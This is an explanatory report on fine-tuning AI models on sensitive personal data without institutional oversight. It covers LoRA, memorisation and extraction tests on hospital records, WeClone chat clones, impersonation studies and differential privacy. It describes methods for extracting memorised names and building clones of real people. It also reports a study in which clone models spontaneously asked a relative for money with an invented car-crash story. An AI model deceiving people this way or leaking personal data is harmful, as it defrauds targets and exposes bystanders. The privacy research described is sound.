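# Fine-tuning capable AI models on sensitive personal data outside institutional oversight

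## What fine-tuning does and what institutional oversight adds

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to make a general model good at one job, such as sorting insurance claims or answering customers in the firm's own tone. The tools are now cheap enough for one person to do the same at home with whatever data they have, such as years of chat logs, a clinic's notes or a folder of photographs. Much of this is sensitive data, meaning personal data whose exposure can do serious harm (health records, private messages, intimate images, and information about finances or sex life). A hospital that wanted to train a model on such data would first have to satisfy an ethics board, a data protection officer and a security team. Small actors (individuals, informal groups and very small firms) have nobody in those roles.

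### How a model learns, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which it uses to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Trillions of these adjustments produce a general model. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits.

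Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on far fewer examples. It adjusts the weights to make the example answers as probable as possible, given their prompts. This objective treats details the model should leave out the same way as habits it should learn. If the next token in a chat log is a digit of somebody's phone number, training raises the probability of that digit just as it would for a comma.

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, takes a lot of memory because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for each one. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines estimates that it takes roughly ten times the hardware needed to run the model. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W,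 the new matrix is W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA at rank 8 instead trains two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of the original matrix's two dimensions. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one trained number for every 256 weights. Multiplying B by A produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so every weight can still change, though only in the limited patterns that rank 8 allows. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

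Fine-tuning with LoRA produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The person who made the adapter can send it in seconds to anyone who has the same base model.

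Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the capacity of the adapter, the small file that LoRA produces. As a very rough rule, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* suggests at least as many trained numbers as there are tokens in the answers to be learned. A rank 32 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, has roughly 88 million trained numbers. A million chat messages of fifteen tokens each would need about a sixth of that, so the adapter is unlikely to be too small to hold the private details in one person's correspondence.

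### Three routes for a small actor

One way to fine-tune a capable model is to use a company's fine-tuning service for a closed model. The customer uploads a dataset, the company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never holds the weights. The company can inspect the data and refuse the job. This option is becoming less available. In January 2027, OpenAI will stop letting its remaining self-serve customers start new fine-tuning jobs.

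A service can also fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* offers models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights. The user writes a short script on an ordinary computer, and the company supplies the expensive hardware. The user can then download the trained weights and run them elsewhere, where the company can no longer see how they are used. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a research team that used both kinds of service in a single study, fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker.

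Finally, a small actor can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machine if its graphics card has enough memory. Unsloth, which makes widely used fine-tuning software, lists minimums of 6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, 26 for 32 billion and 41 for 70 billion. These figures assume that each frozen weight is compressed to 4 bits. At the more usual 16 bits, the same models need 22, 76 and 164 gigabytes. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so at 4 bits it can hold the 32-billion model, but the 70-billion one needs a second card or a rented server.

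Someone who wants to train a model on a diary or therapy notes has good privacy reasons not to upload them to a company. If they fine-tune the model at home, nobody else holds the file, but no outsider is in a position to object either.

Open-weight models trail the frontier, which normally means the best closed models, by some months. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its combined index of capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill. For hacking and other cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months in the summer. The leading open-weight models are too big for a home computer, so these figures describe what a small actor can reach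 through a service or on rented machines. For models that fit on one consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a lag of a year or less, as of August 2025. Even a model a year behind today's frontier can hold a convincing conversation in another person's style.

### Memorisation and contextual privacy

Memorisation means that a model's weights store details from its training examples, and extraction means getting those details out by querying the model. Cooper stresses that the two differ, because some memorised text never appears in the model's outputs. Cooper and co-workers extracted a whole Harry Potter novel of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Researchers usually want a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they rule out coincidence. Phone numbers are much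 shorter than that, so privacy researchers tend to plant known values in the training data and then look for them.

Fine-tuning is more likely than the original training to make a model memorise its data. The original training typically uses each text once, among trillions of tokens, while fine-tuning goes over a small dataset several times. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why attacks that test whether a given text was in the training data work markedly better on fine-tuned models. Repetition within the dataset adds to the effect, and names, addresses and numbers recur constantly in private chat logs. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times in data for four models, trained LoRA adapters on it in three passes, and then prompted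 each model with the words that had come just before the planted value. Two of the models reproduced at least half of the values that had appeared ten times. A third did so only for values that had appeared fifty times. The fourth, which its developer had originally trained with a technique that limits the influence of any single text, never reproduced half. All four models had only 1 or 2 billion weights, so the thresholds may not carry over to bigger ones, although earlier research links larger size to more memorisation.

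Privacy covers more than word-for-word leakage. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that whether sharing information is right or wrong depends on the setting in which someone gave it. Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity, and AI researchers often call it contextual privacy. Judging a flow of information means asking who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about a miscarriage, the doctor can tell a specialist within the terms on which the patient spoke, but telling the patient's employer the same facts would be wrong. Similarly, a fine-tuned model may violate nothing by reciting a friend's address to the model's owner, who has known the address for years. But if the model mentions the friend's divorce to a colleague, the friend would rightly resent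 it, even if the model never quotes a single message. A search for copied text would miss that disclosure.

### What a hospital or university would ask for first

Institutions check such projects because the people whose data is used cannot monitor the projects themselves. Details differ between countries, but a hospital or university that wanted to fine-tune a model on patient records would normally go through steps like the following.

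| Check | What the institution does | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Identifies the consent or the law that permits this use, and limits the project to a stated purpose | Data given for treatment ends up serving an unrelated end |
| Ethics review | Asks a board with no stake in the project to weigh benefits against risks and examine consent | An enthusiastic researcher accepts risks on other people's behalf |
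| Risk assessment | Writes down before training what the model could reveal, to whom, and how staff will test for it | A leak that nobody thought to look for |
| Access control | Lets only named staff reach the records and the model, and logs what they do | Theft, snooping, casual copying of the dataset or adapter |
| Breach reporting | Tells the regulator, and often the people affected, when data escapes | Victims find out too late to protect themselves |
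| Deletion | Sets an end date for the data and handles requests for removal | Old records leak years later from a forgotten disk |

Erasing the dataset does not change the model's weights, so the dependable remedy is to discard the adapter and train a new one without the data of the person who objected. Retraining takes little compute with LoRA, but the remedy works only if nobody else has a copy of the old adapter. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) point out that people seldom know they have anything to object to in the first place, because a model carries no visible trace of whose data went into it.

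These checks do not always work smoothly. Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed start-ups, large technology providers, auditors, regulators and research institutions, and heard that internal processes were fragmented and formal assessments of privacy risk were few. In their view, privacy discussions often overlook fine-tuning, although it is a good stage to apply safeguards because the datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen. Even a flawed process requires someone other than the project's author to read the plan before training starts. A small actor working alone can adopt some of the safeguards in the table, such as encrypting the disk or deleting the dataset afterwards, but cannot provide independent review.

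### Who can be hurt

The person who tunes the model is the first to be exposed, because their own passwords, bank details and confessions are in the same log as everyone else's. Anyone who obtains the adapter or can chat with the model can try to extract this information.

Bystanders are people whose data is in the training set but who had no say in its use. Every private conversation involves at least one other person, and whoever fine-tunes a model on it can consent only for themselves. False statements can harm bystanders as well as true ones, since a model tends to associate a name with whatever often appears near it. Barberá and Popa-Fabre recount how a chatbot named a German journalist, who had covered criminal trials for years, as the culprit in those crimes.

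Later users of the model face a different risk. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model or talks to one online usually cannot check which data went into it or how much of its safety training survived. They may also confide in it. Du and colleagues observe that people tell chatbots personal stories to get advice, and that the conversation histories then contain secrets too. When a small actor runs the model, those histories may be stored on somebody's home computer.

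Someone can also use the model to target third parties, who need not appear in the training data. Du and colleagues describe attackers who use language models to infer private traits from public posts and to write deceptive messages tailored to each recipient. A model fine-tuned on a real person's messages could make such a message sound as if a friend wrote it. The same person can be both bystander and target, as when someone trains a model on a former partner's messages and then uses it to impersonate that partner. Most of the checks in the table start with the records and the people in them. Someone who is only a target is not in those records, so their protection would depend on an ethics board asking what the finished model is for.

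## WeClone and models trained on private chat histories

WeClone is a free program that fine-tunes a language model on its user's chat history and connects the result to a messaging app, where it replies in the user's style. Its code is public on GitHub, a code-sharing site. About 18,400 people had starred the project (roughly, bookmarked it) by 1 December 2026, according to Trendshift's *xming521/WeClone* (2026). Stars measure interest, not how many people have trained a clone. Several smaller projects do much the same with other apps. *Project Introduction* presents a tutorial for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, and the program described in SourcePulse's *chat4u by li-plus* starts by decrypting the user's WeChat database.

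### From chat log to chatbot

The user first exports some conversations. Early versions of WeClone relied on a separate tool to extract messages from WeChat. Since July 2025 the program has also accepted Telegram chats, which Telegram's desktop app can export in a few clicks. The user can include chats with as many contacts as they like, although WeClone's developers advise against group chats. SourcePulse's *WeClone by xming521* lists an extra module that clones a voice from WeChat voice messages.

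WeClone then runs a privacy filter that uses Presidio, a Microsoft tool that searches text for personal identifiers. According to WeClone's *Data Preprocessing* guide, the filter removes phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers, IP addresses, place names, international bank account numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, ages and general ID numbers. The developers warn that it will miss some of these. Users can add their own list of forbidden words, and the program deletes every sentence that contains one.

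The program then turns the conversations into training examples. It merges messages that one person sent in quick succession, and uses the other person's messages as the prompt and the user's reply as the answer, as long as the reply came within a set time. According to WeClone's *Releases* page, each example has also included earlier messages from the same conversation by default since June 2025. An option added in January 2026 includes the relationship between the two speakers. Another language model can score the examples so that the program keeps only the better ones.

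Training produces a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. WeClone's developers call the results at this size average and say that models with 14 billion weights or more tend to do better. They estimate that a 14-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight needs 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a gaming computer can have.

WeClone also includes a test with everyday questions and, by design, no requests for personal information. Users can therefore judge how natural the clone sounds, but not which secrets it might reveal. They can then connect the clone to Telegram, Discord or Slack through free chatbot software. The developers strongly recommend that the clone introduce itself as an "AI Bot" at the start of each conversation, but leave it to the user to set this up.

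### What the filter leaves in

Suppose Tom trains a clone of himself on a chat history that includes ten messages with his friend Mira, five from each of them. After WeClone merges consecutive messages from the same sender, the ten messages become four training examples.

| Prompt: what Mira wrote | Answer: what Tom wrote |
|---|---|
| The lump is cancer. She hasn't told her mother or her boss. (2 messages) | He is so sorry about the cancer, and he won't tell her mother. (1 message) |
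| The operation is on Thursday, and this is the ward's phone number. (1 message) | He will drive her there on Thursday. Does Jonas know? (2 messages) |
| Jonas moved out in March, and nobody else knows. (1 message) | He never trusted Jonas after the gambling. (1 message) |
| How is he doing? (1 message) | He is broke again and his landlord wants him out. (1 message) |

If the filter works perfectly, it removes the ward's phone number but leaves in the messages about the cancer, the break-up and the gambling, because Tom and Mira wrote about them in ordinary words. It also leaves in people's names, which are not on the default list.

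Half of the messages are Mira's. Fine-tuning of this kind normally trains the model to produce only the answers, which are Tom's, but the model still learns Mira's diagnosis from his sympathetic replies. All five of his messages are about Mira or Jonas, another bystander, who never took part in the conversation.

Tom could add "cancer" to the forbidden words. But he would have to remember every such secret in years of messages, and his offer to drive Mira to her operation would stay in the data. Mira is a better judge of what should be removed, but no step in the process involves her. WeClone's developers include a disclaimer, which readers have to click to open, telling users to get authorisation from the people concerned.

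The owner of a real chat archive may have written less than half of its messages. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a clone of the lead author built from 434,085 messages on six platforms. The lead author wrote 38.9% of them. The other people in the conversations, 2,949 in total, wrote the remaining 265,000 or so. Their actual share was larger, because the two dating apps in the archive exported only the lead author's messages.

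Those people had not explicitly consented. The researchers went ahead under ethics review. They replaced names with codes, removed sensitive conversations by hand, did not train a model on the messages, and destroyed the processed archive afterwards. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), another university study, was stricter and excluded the messages of anyone who had not agreed. So ethics review does not guarantee that bystanders have a say, but both studies included precautions that a WeClone user may never think of.

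No filter can remove writing style, since the user wants the model to learn it, and style can itself carry sensitive information. In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the conversations of five people aged 77 to 83, with tags for pauses and speaking speed. A classifier correctly identified which of the five was speaking 44% of the time from the clones' answers, compared with 49% from real answers and 20% from the answers of the model before fine-tuning. A second program estimated each person's score on a 30-point test of memory and thinking, and was off by about one point or less with both the real answers and the clones'. With only five people, the program may have identified the speaker and returned their usual score. Even so, a clone that is recognisable as a particular person can reveal whatever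 else a listener can infer from how that person talks.

### Models of one's friends

WeClone learns to write the user's side of a conversation, but the same chat log can be used to imitate the other side. *WeChatPersona* (zyayoung, 2024) provides code for agents that copy the style of the user's real friends on WeChat. It fine-tunes Baichuan2, a Chinese open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which took ten hours on eight gaming graphics cards. In the published sample, the prompt asks for a chat with a named friend, and the model writes both sides of small talk about which file to download. The model was presumably trained to produce the friends' messages as well as the user's, which would make it more likely to output the friends' own words.

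zyayoung published the code but withheld the trained weights "for privacy reasons". This was a sensible decision, and it cost nothing, since anyone can still use the code with their own friends. But it depended on one person's judgement, and others judge differently. chenyijiu, in *qwen2.5-7b-lora-4-bit*, published an adapter in 2026 that had learned a specific user's style from WeChat records. Anyone can download it. The accompanying description gives the rank, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but has nothing on filtering or on whether the other speakers agreed. The adapter may well be harmless. Someone who downloads it has no easy way to tell, and the people in those chats may not know that it exists.

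### The case for training at home

The best argument for local fine-tuning is that the data never leaves the machine. People who want help with personal messages will often paste them into a cloud chatbot instead. The company then has a copy, which a hacker or an employee might get into or a court might order it to hand over, and the company can change its terms later. If Tom trains his clone at home, Mira's diagnosis stays on a computer that already had it.

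This benefits the bystanders as much as the user. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that criticism centred on the other person in each conversation, who gets no notice and cannot opt out. Mira gets no notice from Tom either, but given the choice, she might well prefer a model on Tom's desk to a company's servers.

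Local fine-tuning also has a privacy advantage over retrieval, the usual way of building a clone on a cloud model. In retrieval, a program looks up relevant old messages and puts them in the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues' system sent Google about 25,000 tokens of the author's old conversations for every reply, although the researchers had removed names first and Google's paid terms say that it does not use such prompts to improve its products. A local adapter makes this transfer unnecessary. Retrieval can also run at home with a small model, but then the user gives up the quality of the cloud model.

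*Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* makes a similar case for email. People may reasonably hesitate to upload their whole email archive to a third party, so the researchers designed Panza, an assistant that drafts emails in the user's own style. If Tom uses his clone only in this way, keeps it on an encrypted disk, and lets nobody else talk to it, it is hard to name anyone he has harmed.

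WeClone weakens this protection in two optional steps. The user can have an online model score the training examples or describe the photographs in words, and either option sends private material to an outside company. WeClone does the scoring locally by default. Connecting the clone to a messaging app is a bigger change. The training data stays local, but everyone who chats with the clone can ask it questions, including people who know Mira.

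The project seems to be moving towards more protection for personal data. A November 2026 post on X, reproduced by Trendshift, describes a version of WeClone that organises long-term memories by areas such as work, family and health, with fine-tuning as an extra. This version encrypts data locally by default and lets the user set a privacy level for each item. The post also tells users to ask other people for consent before using their messages.

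### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

An ordinary chatbot can also imitate someone from a prompt. If it does so as well as a fine-tuned model, tools like WeClone add little to the danger of impersonation. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and much of it comes from older models.

Shi and colleagues made clones of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them, from acquaintances to close family. Each judge chatted for three minutes at a time with either the real person or a clone, and knew they might be talking to an AI. All but one of the clones below could also look up facts in a memory system built from the person's messages.

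| Chat partner | Source of the style | Judges took it for the real person |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on the full history | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no memory system | Fine-tuned on the full history | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sample chat in the prompt | 25.0% |
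| o1 | Sample chat in the prompt | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | Sample chat in the prompt | 5.4% |

A small open-weight model fine-tuned on enough of a person's messages imitated their texting clearly better than much more capable prompted models, and the computing cost less than $5. With 500 examples, it only matched them. The prompted models tended to sound too polished or too enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Even friends and siblings struggled to spot a clone if they rarely texted the person.

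However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to prompting. The prompted models had a single sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to learn the style from, and all three date from 2024. A current model with thousands of messages in its prompt might do much better, though more samples don't always help. When *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to twenty excerpts from an author, performance peaked at five.

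Newer models also have trouble imitating ordinary people's style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, writing samples from 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new reviews in the same style. Software then measured whether each new review was close enough to the sample to pass as the same author's work. Most of the models usually failed. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely because it reused whole phrases and sentences from the samples. Such software may detect differences that a friend glancing at a phone would miss, so the result is better evidence about forensic detection than about whether the models can fool people.

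In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning by using the same 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 100 public figures. One version had 100 questions and answers from the person's interviews in its prompt, and the other used an adapter trained on about 1,375 of them. The fine-tuned version matched the person's personality slightly better (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted known facts more often (16.6% of answers against 13.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know.

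However, their fine-tuned version scored 79.0% on multiple-choice questions about the person, compared with 75.4% for the prompted one. This suggests that facts from the interviews did get into the weights, even if the model often failed to use them when it answered freely. If the same holds for private chats, a clone that gets Mira's story wrong in conversation may still have the correct version stored.

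Wellyanto and colleagues tested a clone of one author that used Gemini 1.5 Pro with retrieval and no fine-tuning. The judges were 20 men who had known him for between 2 and 13 years and were not told that an AI was involved. In ten rounds the clone competed with a friend of the author who was also pretending to be him, and the judges picked the clone seven times. In twenty rounds it competed with the author himself and won seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Afterwards, the researchers asked the judges whether any player might have been an AI, and 14 of the 20 had suspected nothing. Those who noticed something odd mentioned too many emojis, repeated phrases and a reluctance to argue.

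Wellyanto and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style and retrieval was better at opinions and preferences. This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. Fine-tuning probably still has an advantage in long, casual conversations, but prompting is likely to be good enough for a single convincing message and takes much less work.

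### Clones made without consent

The people best placed to clone someone from private messages are those who received them, such as former partners, colleagues and relatives, because a stranger would have to steal the messages first. Unlike in most data theft, the person who misuses the data often obtained it legitimately.

There is some demand for such clones. Trendshift lists a project with about 2,700 stars whose entire description is "ex-partner skill" in Chinese. In AI software, a skill is usually a set of written instructions for an existing model, so this one probably involves no training. Another listed project, ChatDouble, uses retrieval to build bots of the user's friends from real chat histories. People evidently don't need fine-tuning to imitate someone they know.

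A clone of a former partner can wrong that person even if it never leaks a fact or fools anybody. The former partner wrote the messages to someone they trusted, and did not agree to become a program that keeps answering after the relationship is over. In terms of contextual privacy, the messages have moved from a relationship into a simulation of one. How serious this is depends a lot on the use. A widow who privately rereads old messages with a model's help is in a different position from a man who shows friends a bot of his ex. Wellyanto and colleagues see interactive archives of the dead as a promising use, but the dead can no longer be asked for permission, and their messages may contain secrets of living people. The lead author also found it a heavy emotional burden to go through old conversations with former partners and with friends who had died.

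Fraud is the more obvious danger. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in 2023 that criminals could use language models to imitate the style of particular people, as Gupta and Ishihara note. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested could be led to take part in a financial deception. Many refused a direct request, but when the researchers included an account name for the payment app Venmo, models asked for money without being told to. In one example, a clone told its "mom" about a car crash, a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills. The clone was a prompted Claude model with access to the person's memories that had not been fine-tuned.

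The known cases of this kind of deception predate language models. Gupta and Ishihara cite two British cases, those of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators themselves wrote and sent text messages in the victim's style to mislead investigators. Shi and colleagues, Wellyanto and colleagues, and Gupta and Ishihara all warn about AI impersonation, but none documents a real victim of a model fine-tuned on private chats. This is only weak evidence that no such victims exist, because a target who believes the clone has no reason to report anything, and an investigator with a fake message may be unable to tell how it was produced.

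Banning tools like WeClone would do little to stop impersonation, since prompting works too. The risk that fine-tuning adds comes more from the adapter, which combines a person's style with some of their secrets and works offline, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. The owner of a retrieval system can remove Mira's messages by deleting them from the archive, but removing them from a fine-tuned model requires training a new adapter, and copies of the old one may still exist.

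Targets can defend themselves simply by asking about current events or the other person's surroundings. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, judges who did this consistently caught the clones, while asking "Are you AI?" did not work. Such questions should help against a typical WeClone bot, because fine-tuning leaves it unable to use tools such as web search. A prompted model with internet access could look up last night's football result, but it would still have to guess the weather outside the real person's window.

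## Hospital records and four defences against leakage

A chat clone has to repeat what its user would write, so some leakage is unavoidable. Many medical models don't need to repeat personal details. For example, a model that drafts follow-up plans from doctors' letters never has to output a patient's name, and a doctor who fine-tunes one might reasonably expect it not to learn any names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this expectation on real records from a university hospital in Munich, then tried four ways to reduce the leakage.

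### Names that appear only in the inputs

The main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries, the letters a hospital sends to a patient's next doctor. The model read each letter and wrote the section on follow-up care. Szep and colleagues left the names in the letters but masked them in the follow-up sections, so no training answer contained a name. In two other tasks, the model extracted facts about bone tumours from 2,553 pathology reports and sorted about 30,000 synthetic financial texts, written in seven languages, into 52 types.

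Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with a LoRA adapter of rank 8. A small actor could train this on a gaming computer. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between the model's follow-up plans and the real ones from 0.52 to about 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

### The true-prefix test

The researchers used the true-prefix test to look for memorised names. If a letter contained the words "We discharged Mr Wagner today", for example, they would give the model the 50 tokens ending with "We discharged Mr" and count a success if it continued with "Wagner".

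Formally, let c be the real text before a name and s the name itself, which is N tokens long. The name is extractable if

s = arg max f(s′ | c), over all s′ of N tokens,

where f(s′ | c) is the probability that the model gives to the continuation s′ after the text c. In other words, the real name has to be the most probable of all continuations of its length. Nobody can check them all, so the researchers let the model choose the most probable token at each step, a shortcut known as greedy decoding. In an enhanced version of the test, they also gave the model the first letter of the name, here "W".

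The table shows how many names seven models produced before and after fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, with the number of distinct names in brackets.

| Model | Regular test, before | Regular test, after | Enhanced test, before | Enhanced test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 (6) | 6 (5) | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (13) | 8 (7) | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
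| Gemma 3 1B | 4 (3) | 3 (3) | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 (7) | 19 (13) | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 (39) | 40 (32) | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 (3) | 7 (3) | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The count for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. The 91 was also unusually high. When Szep and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting points, they got 29, 36, 36 and 36. In the regular test, the count for this model stayed at 1. The three largest models all produced fewer names in the enhanced test after fine-tuning than before.

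A model can "extract" names from letters it has never seen. Some of these successes are probably lucky guesses, since a common German surname is not hard to guess from its initial. In other cases the name may already have appeared earlier in the 50 tokens. Planted random strings avoid this problem. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains that nobody can infer them from the rest of the data, so a model that reproduces one must have memorised it. With real names, the best available evidence of memorisation is the small difference between the two columns. The researchers' figures imply that the summaries contained about 30,000 names, so even 91 successes is a rate of around 0.3%.

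Fine-tuning can reduce the count because it also changes how the model writes. The follow-up plans had placeholders in place of names, and fine-tuning raised the number of placeholders in the model's test output from 1,788 to 4,507. But some information about the names entered the weights. On average, the fine-tuned model gave the real names a clearly higher probability than the original model did, even when it did not output them.

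The other two datasets add little evidence of leakage. The model produced no names from the pathology reports in either version of the test, before or after fine-tuning. On the financial texts, the success rate for personal details rose from 10.0% to 11.3%, but these texts repeat placeholder names such as "John Doe", which any model can guess.

Szep and colleagues consider the true-prefix test a lower bound because other prompts drew out far more names. One prompt told the model it was taking part in a data recovery task. The researchers counted every output that matched any name in the dataset. By that count, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names in the regular test, but the original model produced 17,282 with the same prompt. The prompt seems to have made both models write a lot of names, many of which happened to belong to someone in the records.

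### Repetition and what the attacker already holds

Szep and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how often a name appeared in the discharge summaries and how often the model produced it, although researchers usually expect models to memorise text that appears often in training data. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237), and a name had to appear about twenty more times to be extracted once more. Names in the letterheads, which are no help in planning follow-up care, were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

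Repetition can still increase leakage. The comparison with frequency counted any output that matched a name in the dataset as an extraction, so lucky guesses probably obscured the pattern. Experiments with planted secrets provide clearer evidence. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, added 100 invented patients to 5,000 synthetic medical records. Each invented patient took a drug with a made-up name, and their record appeared between 1 and 64 times. Leakage generally increased with the number of copies, as Noor and co-workers also found for planted email addresses and phone numbers.

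The true-prefix test also assumes that the attacker already has access to the model and the exact words that came before the name in a real letter. Someone with an anonymised copy of the records would have those words and could try to put the names back, but most outsiders would not have them. An attacker who starts with a person's name and wants the diagnosis would need a different method, and the true-prefix results provide little evidence of how well that would work.

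In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who has only redacted text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on reports about cyberattacks, removed the sensitive details from a copy of the reports, and used the remaining text as prompts. The model revealed about 13% of the email addresses and 12% to 22% of the items in other categories, such as domain names and software versions. These rates are much higher than in Munich, but the researchers trained for 14 passes over the data and reported no comparison with a model that had not seen the reports. Some of the items, such as port number 80, are also easy to guess.

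### What differential privacy promises

The best-known defence is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence the finished model. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record changed. Let M be the training program, which involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the definition as

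Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

So one person's record can raise the probability of any result an attacker hopes for by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. Szep and colleagues set δ to one in 100,000.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. Suppose Mira, the cancer patient from the chat log, has one record in a hospital's dataset. A model trained without it might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a sentence about her with the right diagnosis. If her record is included and ε = 2, that chance can grow by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, which keeps it below 1 in 1,000. With ε = 8, the factor is e⁸ ≈ 2,981, and the guarantee allows a chance of about 30%.

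To get this guarantee, the training program limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. A smaller ε requires more noise. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing anyone does to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the data. The guarantee therefore still holds if the adapter ends up on the internet.

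The actual leakage is usually far below the limit. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given text had been in the fine-tuning data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect identification. For LoRA adapters trained on text similar to the model's original training data, the average score was 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.71 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1. For less similar text, it was 0.93, 0.64 and 0.58. At ε = 8, the same formal guarantee therefore gave somewhat less protection to text that resembled the original training data.

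### Why protecting a record may not protect a person

The definition covers a change to one record, but patients usually have several. Removing each of Mira's records multiplies the permitted factor by e^ε, so removing all k of them makes it e^(kε), and δ grows too.

For hospital data, this quickly makes the guarantee worthless. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, an average of 14 notes each. At ε = 2, the factor for a patient with 14 notes is e²⁸, more than a trillion. The notes also overlap, because doctors copy text from one visit to the next. Of the memorised passages that were both medically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

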